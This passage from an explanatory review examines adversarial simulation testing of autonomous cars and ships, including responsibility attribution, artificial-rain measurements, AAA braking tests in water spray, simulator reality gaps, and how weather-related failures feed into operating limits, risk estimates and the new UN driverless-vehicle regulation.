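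Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, check for this by rerunning the encounter with a reference driver controlling the tested car's speed, while the other vehicle follows exactly the same path as before. They hold the tested system responsible if the reference driver avoids the collision, but not if the reference driver also crashes.

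The main reference driver is based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, whose standard is how a careful and competent human would respond. After a reaction delay, the reference driver brakes gently or hard depending on the risk, but it stays on the tested car's original path.

The CARS adversary controls one vehicle at a time. At each step, it ranks nearby vehicles by estimated threat, and it switches to another vehicle only after that vehicle has ranked highest for five steps in a row. A model trained on recorded traffic proposes the controlled vehicle's movements for the next two seconds. Reinforcement learning then adjusts this model to make collisions more likely.

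Xiao and colleagues compared CARS with other adversaries on recorded city traffic. They also tested a simplified version of CARS that represents possible movements with one bell curve instead of a mixture of eight. In the table, motion counts as unrealistic if the vehicle exceeds a limit on acceleration, sideways acceleration, or how quickly acceleration changes.

| Adversary | Collisions for which the tested system was responsible | Average share of time with unrealistic motion |
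|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7% | 36% |
| Rule-based interception | 21% | 73% |
| SafeSim | 45% | 13% |
| CARS, one bell curve | 45% | 27% |
| CARS | 89% | 0.04% |

The two versions of CARS differ more when both criteria apply. Of the collisions that the reference driver could avoid, 97 per cent had fully realistic motion with the full version and 25 per cent with the simplified version. About 86 per cent of all collisions with the full version therefore met both criteria, compared with 11 per cent with the simplified version.

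Xiao and colleagues describe responsibility as part of what CARS optimises, but their published reward formula has no term for the reference driver. The formula rewards approaching the tested car, staying close to its path and hitting it, and penalises taking too long. The high share of avoidable collisions may therefore come from the realistic motion and gradual approach, with responsibility checked afterwards.

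The result also depends on the reference driver. Xiao and colleagues found the tested system responsible for 80 per cent of the collisions when they used a Japanese model of a careful driver as the reference, and for 97 per cent when they used RSS. All three reference drivers avoided 74 per cent of the collisions and none avoided 2 per cent, so responsibility for the remaining 24 per cent depends on the choice of reference.

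All of these figures are shares of collisions, so they don't measure how often the tested system crashes. In the replay, the other vehicle repeats its recorded path even when the reference driver brakes earlier, but the original adversary might have adjusted and caused a collision anyway. Because the reference driver can only brake, it may fail to avoid collisions that a human could avoid by steering. This may partly explain why the share fell to 58 per cent on German roundabouts. The method does not yet cover pedestrians, who would need their own rules for responsibility.

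Corso and colleagues consider the car at fault if it broke a rule before the collision. A car that brakes too late is therefore at fault even if braking on time would not have prevented the collision, whereas Xiao and colleagues consider it at fault only if the reference driver would have avoided the collision.

### Searching behaviour and starting conditions together

The crosswalk searches fix the starting positions and vary what happens afterwards. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) also varies the starting positions. It tests two driving programs on a simulated two-lane motorway with one other car, which the adversary controls.

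In the first stage, the adversary learns when to change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Both cars start at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with the adversary's car 32 to 80 metres ahead. The program saves the adversary's sequence of actions whenever it causes a valid collision.

The second stage replays these actions from new starting conditions. A genetic algorithm chooses which sequence to replay and sets each car's position, lane, intended lane, direction and speed. The tested car still reacts during the run, but the other car repeats its recorded actions whatever the tested car does, so the second stage is a parametric test.

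Both stages reject collisions that the other car caused by driving unfairly. The main criterion is a safe distance between a leading car at speed *v*_l and a following car at speed *v*_f:

*d*_safe = (*v*_f² − *v*_l²) / (2 × 5) + 0.2*v*_f + 5.

Here the speeds are in metres per second, both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the following car reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the minimum gap is 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the follower travels at 29 and the leader at 20, the safe distance rises to 55 metres. A collision is invalid if the adversary's car cut in or braked in front of the tested car at less than the safe distance, moved sideways without leaving enough space between the cars, or accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane.

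Responsibility under this definition depends on how the adversary drove, not on whether another driver would have avoided the collision. It also depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance between two cars both travelling at 25 metres per second would be 30 metres instead of 10. If the adversary cut in 15 metres ahead and a collision followed, it would then be the adversary's fault, whereas the same collision counts against the tested car under the published rule.

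As written, the check may also discard some real failures. It marks a collision as invalid if the adversary's car accelerated behind the tested car at any earlier point in the run, even if that acceleration did not contribute to the collision.

Humeniuk and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives: random actions, a genetic algorithm that chose a fixed sequence of actions, an earlier learning adversary rewarded for any collision, and their own first-stage adversary used alone. Each method was allowed 4000 test runs. The genetic algorithm found more valid failures than the earlier learning adversary, even though that adversary could react during the run, probably because its reward didn't distinguish valid from invalid collisions. The first-stage adversary did better than the other three alternatives.

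According to the paper's summary, adding the second stage increased the number of valid failures by about 60 to 70 per cent. In a later comparison, the increase was about 78 per cent for one of the two driving programs. The full method used 3000 runs for the first stage and 1000 for the second, and found roughly 200 distinct failures per program.

The paper shows the counts only in charts and doesn't separate them by stage, so the second stage's share can only be estimated roughly. If the full method found 60 per cent more failures than the first-stage adversary did with all 4000 runs, that adversary found about 125. It should find no more than that with 3000 runs, so the second stage contributed at least 75 of the 200 failures from a quarter of the runs. The second stage would have had nothing to replay without the first, so this doesn't show that it is better on its own.

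The gain may also come partly from a wider choice of starting conditions. Unlike the first stage, the second allowed speeds from 20 to 29 metres per second and let the cars start at a slight angle to the road. For the program with the 78 per cent gain, the genetic algorithm found 31 per cent more failures than random choice of the new starting conditions did. Random choice would therefore have found about 36 per cent more failures than the first-stage adversary, although Humeniuk and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant.

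The missing comparison is a search over starting conditions with an ordinary driver in the other car. If it found many of the same failures, the starting conditions would be enough to cause them, but if it found almost none, the failures would also need the adversary's behaviour. Replaying harmful actions from new positions cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Humeniuk and colleagues grouped the 200 failures by sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and found about 12 patterns per program, so the failures did not represent 200 separate weaknesses. In some patterns, the tested car changed lanes without enough room, and in others it failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. Engineers could work on both problems without changing the sensors.

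### Two ships and one evasive turn

In Sitorus and colleagues' own experiment, a ship's collision-avoidance system has a known weakness because it responds to only one threat at a time. The system predicts how close each nearby ship will come and how soon, and combines this with how fast the gap is closing to select the most dangerous one. It then reduces the throttle to half and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. Until the next assessment, it does not consider whether this turn brings the ship closer to another.

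The adversary controls two other ships by changing their routes. When one of them nears a waypoint, the adversary can choose the direction and distance of its next waypoint. Each ship can receive up to five new waypoints, so the adversary sets at most 20 numbers per run, compared with 600 per pedestrian at the crosswalk. The reward encourages interception but penalises abrupt changes of direction.

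After each of five separate training runs, the main version of the adversary, which remembers earlier observations, caused collisions in 64 to 69 of 100 traffic situations. A version without memory caused collisions in 58 to 71, and its average was only 1.6 lower, so the experiment does not show a clear benefit from memory. The adversary was tested on the same 100 situations it was trained on, so the results do not show how well it would do in new ones.

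The collisions are consistent with the known weakness but don't prove that it caused them. Sitorus and colleagues don't report any runs with only one threatening ship, or a collision count for the two ships on their original straight routes. An earlier version of the method with one adversarial ship found near-collisions but no collisions. This supports the weakness as the cause, but the newer version also changed the reward and the choice of waypoints.

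A freezing test would begin with both ships on their original routes. The tester would then remove one ship, train an adversary to control the other, and compare the results with those for two ships. Another test would replace the avoidance system with one that considers both threats before turning. If most collisions remained, the fixed turn or some other limitation would better explain them.

The adversary did rely on the system's fixed turn to starboard. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the system to turn to port instead, the same adversary's collisions fell from 68 to 19 in 100 situations. After further training with both kinds of turn, it caused 55. A tester who stopped before the further training could have concluded that turning to port was much safer, but most of the drop occurred because the adversary had learned to exploit the starboard turn.

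Starting conditions also limited what the adversary could do. In one situation without a collision, one of its ships started too far away to intercept the tested ship and the other was too slow, so the result is not evidence that the avoidance system works. The collisions also do not show that the system should have avoided them, because the study has no equivalent of Xiao and colleagues' reference driver.

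### What these tests can say about weather

A failure found in a simulator that doesn't model weather can occur there without bad weather. But these searches, like any other, can't show the effect of a setting they leave out.

This applies most clearly to Humeniuk and colleagues' motorway. The tested car receives the exact positions and speeds of both vehicles, so it has no camera that fog could obscure. The car's failures occur even with perfect information, but the search doesn't test the effect of weather. The crosswalk searches come slightly closer to testing it, because rain or fog could cause measurement errors like those the adversary controls. They still leave out slippery roads and pedestrians the sensors miss altogether.

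Xiao and colleagues do not vary the weather either, so their results do not show that responsibility stays the same when the weather changes. On a wet road, the reference driver would need more distance to stop and might crash too, unless it had driven more slowly from the start.

The same applies to the motorway study's safe distance. If rain halved both cars' braking, the safe distance between a follower travelling at 29 metres per second and a leader at 20 would rise from 55 to 99 metres. A cut-in 70 metres ahead would be fair on a dry road but not on a wet one, so the validity check would need to change with the weather.

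The ship simulator includes wind and surface current, but the adversary can't change them, and Sitorus and colleagues don't report their settings. We therefore can't tell whether the collisions happened in calm conditions, or whether they would happen as often in a strong wind.

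## From simulated failures to a safety claim

Most of the failures so far happened in simulators. Before an engineer can use them in a claim about a real car, the test conditions have to match conditions on the road, and the real car has to fail for the same reasons as the simulated one. Physical rain tests show that even the first requirement is hard to meet.

### One drizzle setting, six kinds of rain

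Test tracks usually describe artificial rain by its *nominal intensity*, the millimetres per hour that the equipment is set to deliver. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, measured what a single "drizzle" setting produced under three nozzles. At 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, a laser instrument counted the drops and sorted them by size and falling speed.

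The rain varies along a sensor's path through this area, so they rated whole paths instead of single points. The *path-equivalent intensity* is the intensity of real rain that a path best represents. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each point, find real rain of about the same intensity in a library of more than 10,000 one-minute samples, recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China.
2. Score how closely the artificial drops match the real ones in size and speed. Drops of a kind that real rain doesn't contain lower the score.
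3. Average the intensity along the path, and weight each point by its realism score.
4. Calculate the standard error of this average. Enlarge it if the drops are unrealistic, or if a lidar's view of a dummy 20 metres away differs from its view in real rain.

Suppose a path has two points, one with rain of 10 millimetres per hour and a realism score of 0.2, and the other with rain of 4 millimetres per hour and a score of 0.6. The plain average is 7, but the path-equivalent intensity is (0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 4) / 0.8 = 5.5, because the lighter rain is more realistic and so gets more weight.

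The table gives results for five measured paths and a sixth, interpolated between paths IV and V. The last column compares the drops along each path with real rain at that path's equivalent intensity.

| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Path-equivalent intensity (mm/h) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
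| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

Paths IV and V are only about half a metre apart, but path IV represents twice as much rain. If a car fails in real rain above 10 millimetres per hour, it might fail on path IV and pass on path V with the equipment at the same setting. The wettest paths had the least realistic drops. Drops were most realistic on path V, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy there than in real rain. Xia and colleagues therefore prefer paths IV and VI, which do reasonably well on every measure.

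The uncertainty bands are probably too narrow. The nine measured intensities on path IV have a standard deviation of about 1.9 millimetres per hour, so the standard error of their average should be about 0.6. The published figure is 0.18 before the enlargement and 0.31 after it, perhaps because the calculation counts interpolated points as separate measurements. The study also covers only one facility, one setting and one type of sensor.

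Other facilities have similar problems. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at CARISSMA, a German test centre, where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. At the French PAVIN platform, a setting of 175 produced about 139. They also cite a lidar test in which the number of points on a target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. Someone who knew only the nominal intensities could have concluded that the heaviest rain affected the lidar less than moderate rain did.

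### Three cars braking in artificial rain

Some older tests measured the whole car's response instead of a single sensor's. *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) reports track tests that AAA, the American motoring organisation, ran on four 2020 car models. These cars had driver-assistance systems, which leave a human in charge, so the results are weak evidence about today's driverless cars. They do show how much the effect of rain can vary between cars.

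AAA sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen and ran the wipers. The road stayed dry, and the spray didn't reach the radar. The tests therefore isolate rain's effect on the camera and leave out the longer stopping distance on a wet road. The spray is also hard to compare with real rain. On a parked car with a windscreen of one square metre, it would correspond to 60 millimetres per hour, but a moving car runs into more drops, so lighter rain could wet the glass as much.

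In the braking test, each car approached a stationary dummy car at 25 or 35 miles per hour, and the driver did not brake. AAA left out the fourth model, a Volkswagen Tiguan, because its emergency brake relies only on radar. The table shows how many of the runs ended in a collision.

| Car | 25 mph, dry | 25 mph, spray | 35 mph, dry | 35 mph, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
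| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AAA reports a collision rate of 17 per cent at 25 miles per hour and 33 per cent at 35 in the runs with spray. The first figure appears to be based on 12 runs, but AAA stopped testing the Toyota at that speed after two collisions and drove only ten, so the actual rate was 20 per cent.

The increase came entirely from one car, which neither average shows. The Toyota hit the dummy in five of six runs with spray and none of eight dry runs. If the spray had made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling in the spray runs would be about 0.3 per cent. The other two cars had one collision in 16 runs with spray and two in 16 dry runs. Wet glass was nearly sufficient for the Toyota to collide and seems to have been necessary. It made no difference to whether the Hyundai stopped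 in time.

All four cars were tested for lane keeping at 45 miles per hour, with the driver's hands lightly on the wheel. They crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs with spray (69 per cent). The Volkswagen left the lane in all four of its spray runs. The Toyota left it in two of its four spray runs and one of its four dry runs, so spray was not necessary for that failure.

### How a simulator can change the ranking

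Simulated tests add another source of error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes *false confidence*, where the simulator misses a failure that would happen on the road, from *false alarms*, where the simulator produces a failure that would not happen on the road.

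Both errors can change which parameter looks dominant. System D from earlier fails when either the fog density or the pedestrian's delay exceeds 0.95. Suppose one simulator models this correctly. A second gives the driving program the exact positions of everything around it, so fog has no effect. A third exaggerates the fog, so the car fails whenever the density exceeds 0.5.

| Simulator | Failure rate | First-order index, fog | First-order index, delay |
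|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fog | 9.75% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Exact positions | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Exaggerated fog | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The first two simulators give the same verdict in 95 per cent of runs, so overall agreement may look reassuring even when one simulator completely misses a parameter's influence. A tester can learn more by running the same tests in both simulators and analysing what the disagreements depend on. Here, fog explains 95 per cent of the variance in whether the two simulators agree, which would be a reason not to use the second one to study fog.

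In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) use disagreements of this kind to speed up a search. They first run a sample of scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. They then train a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two simulators will give the same verdict. During the search, the program uses the fast simulator when the classifier predicts agreement and the slow one otherwise.

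The tests covered two driving programs in three scenarios: a pedestrian crossing, a car cutting in and a motorway lane change. In the first two scenarios, the fast simulator supplied exact positions, while the slow one simulated lidar. On average, searching with both simulators found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the slow simulator as searching with the slow one alone, and used 31 per cent fewer slow runs. The searches varied speeds, distances and traffic but not weather, so they do not show how the choice of simulator affects the ranking of fog or rain. A failure confirmed in the slow simulator also may not happen on a road.

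To confirm such failures, testers would have to compare several parts of the system with reality. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 of the 235 studies report more than one kind of measure, such as how closely the sensor data and the car's behaviour each match reality. Even when the simulated images are realistic, the car may respond to them differently from the way it responds to a real street. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that testers should evaluate a simulator against the particular claim they want to make. For a claim about a fog limit, testers could repeat a few runs on a track just above and just below the limit, measuring the fog itself rather than relying on the equipment's setting.

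### When an operating limit helps

If real tests confirm that a car fails only in dense fog, as system A does, the developer can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain. This prevents the failures only if the car can recognise the fog in time and respond safely.

AAA's tests suggest that recognition can't be assumed. *Rained Out*, AAA's press release about the tests, says that some systems may warn the driver or switch off in extreme situations, but that the tested conditions triggered no alert or warning. A written limit on rain would have helped in those runs only if the driver had noticed the rain and taken over.

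A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 11 metres every second, so if its fog detector averages over ten seconds, the car could be more than 100 metres into a fog bank before it responds. If it responds by stopping in its lane, it may also be hit from behind in dense fog.

Slowing down is sometimes enough to avoid a collision. In the fog that hides everything beyond 8 metres, the car at the crossing could stop for a pedestrian standing in the lane if it drove at about 22 miles per hour instead of 25 and braked the instant the pedestrian came into view. If it braked half a second later, it would have to be driving at no more than about 16 miles per hour. The limit could therefore be based on the distance at which the car can reliably detect a person, which affects its safety more directly than rain in millimetres per hour.

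None of this helps with system C, which fails whenever the pedestrian steps out late. The developer has to change how the car behaves near pedestrians or restrict where it drives. BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*). Restricting a car to motorways keeps it away from most pedestrians in any weather, but other drivers can still make dangerous moves. Some of the remaining collisions may also be impossible for any driver to avoid.

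System B fails only when dense fog and a late step occur together, so the developer can treat either cause. A reliable limit on driving in fog would remove all the failures. If the developer instead improved the car so that it failed only for delays above 0.75, rather than 0.5, half the failures would remain. Improving the car may still be better if the route is often foggy and the car has to keep running. System D needs both remedies because either cause alone makes it fail.

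### Are failures in fog trivial?

A failure found in dense fog matters if the operational design domain includes such fog, because the developer has declared the car fit to drive in it. This is true even though every engineer knows that cameras see badly in fog. If the car would never drive in such fog, it is fair to object that the search has found nothing new, and the tester should cap the fog at the edge of the domain and search again.

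The failures then matter more the more often the condition occurs. Each condition's contribution to the overall risk is its probability times the failure rate within it, as in the earlier calculation for fog and no fog.

The following numbers are invented. The same car operates in an inland city and a coastal one. The risk is how many times the car fails per 100,000 encounters with pedestrians.

| Condition | Failures per 100,000 encounters in it | Share of encounters, inland | Contribution to risk, inland | Share of encounters, coast | Contribution to risk, coast |
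|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Rain | 10 | 9.99% | 1.0 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Dense fog | 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 5% | 100 |
| All | | 100% | 3.0 | 100% | 103.1 |

In both cities, the car is a thousand times as likely to fail in dense fog as in clear air, but fog accounts for 7 per cent of the risk in the inland city and 97 per cent in the coastal one.

Suppose the developer can either stop the car from driving in dense fog or improve its handling of pedestrians, which would halve its failures in clear air and rain but not in fog. Inland, the fog rule lowers the risk per encounter from 3.0 to 2.8, and better handling of pedestrians lowers it to 1.6. On the coast, the fog rule lowers it from 103.1 to 3.3, while better handling lowers it only to 101.6.

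The fog rule also depends on the car recognising dense fog. If the car misses it in 5 per cent of the encounters where it occurs, the risk on the coast is 8.5 instead of 3.3. The rule would still be well worth having, but undetected fog would account for most of the remaining risk.

The shares must be measured in encounters, not hours. If people walk less in the rain, a city where it rains 15 per cent of the time will have fewer than 15 per cent of its encounters in the rain. The calculation also counts all failures equally. To account for severity, the developer would multiply each contribution by the average harm per failure.

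A rare condition can matter more than its frequency suggests if it defeats several safeguards at once. In Werling and colleagues' example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car doesn't brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data as testing the sensors separately.

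Now suppose that in one encounter in 2000, dense fog blinds the camera and the lidar together. The car then fails to brake in at least 50 encounters in 100,000, about 45 times the estimate. A sample of 1000 encounters would probably not include any such fog. Werling and colleagues describe independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. If a search repeatedly ends in dense fog, engineers could learn where the independence assumption fails, even if no single failure surprises them.

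### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for dangers caused by the limits of perception and decision-making rather than by faults. Xia and colleagues describe rain as a typical triggering condition for such dangers. They add that two related standards, ISO 34502 and ISO 34503, treat weather, visibility and road surface conditions as key elements in describing tests and operational design domains. A tester who records these can at least calculate a separate failure rate for each condition.

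According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 does no more than mention sensitivity analysis. They write that, for cars that don't rely on a driver's constant supervision, the standard suggests breaking down an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how to do this. If they are right, the standard does not prescribe a test of whether failures depend on a few settings. Werling and colleagues have a reason to emphasise this gap, because they offer their own framework to fill it.

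That framework, which supported the approval of BMW's traffic-jam system, does use sensitivity analysis. The engineers estimate uncertainties in the car and its surroundings from experiments, field data and expert judgement, then simulate randomly drawn runs to estimate the remaining risk and how sensitive it is to the inputs. Because the runs come from stated distributions rather than from an adversary, they can support a claim about failure rates if the distributions and the simulator are realistic.

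The United Nations rules are newer. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, sets out harmonised requirements for use worldwide. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what that text requires of manufacturers:

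- a safety management system
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service

UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that explains how to assess the credibility of simulations but adds no new obligations.

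The one-paragraph summary of the Global Technical Regulation doesn't mention triggering conditions, sensitivity analysis or any test of what the failures an adversary finds depend on, but a summary this short is weak evidence about the full text. A Council of the EU paper prepared before the vote lists the new regulation only by title, so it doesn't show how the EU's own rules for automated driving treat these subjects.

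Even a rule that required sensitivity analysis might not require the kind discussed here. To show that a simulator is credible, a manufacturer might vary its uncertain parts, such as tyre grip or the way fog scatters light, and check how much the results change. This shows which parts have to be accurate, but not whether the car's failures need fog, a badly timed step by a pedestrian, or both.

A manufacturer could still include a freezing test in its safety case, as evidence that a proposed operating limit removes the failures it is meant to remove. The required monitoring could then help check the rest of the argument, including the assumption about how often the vehicles encounter dense fog.
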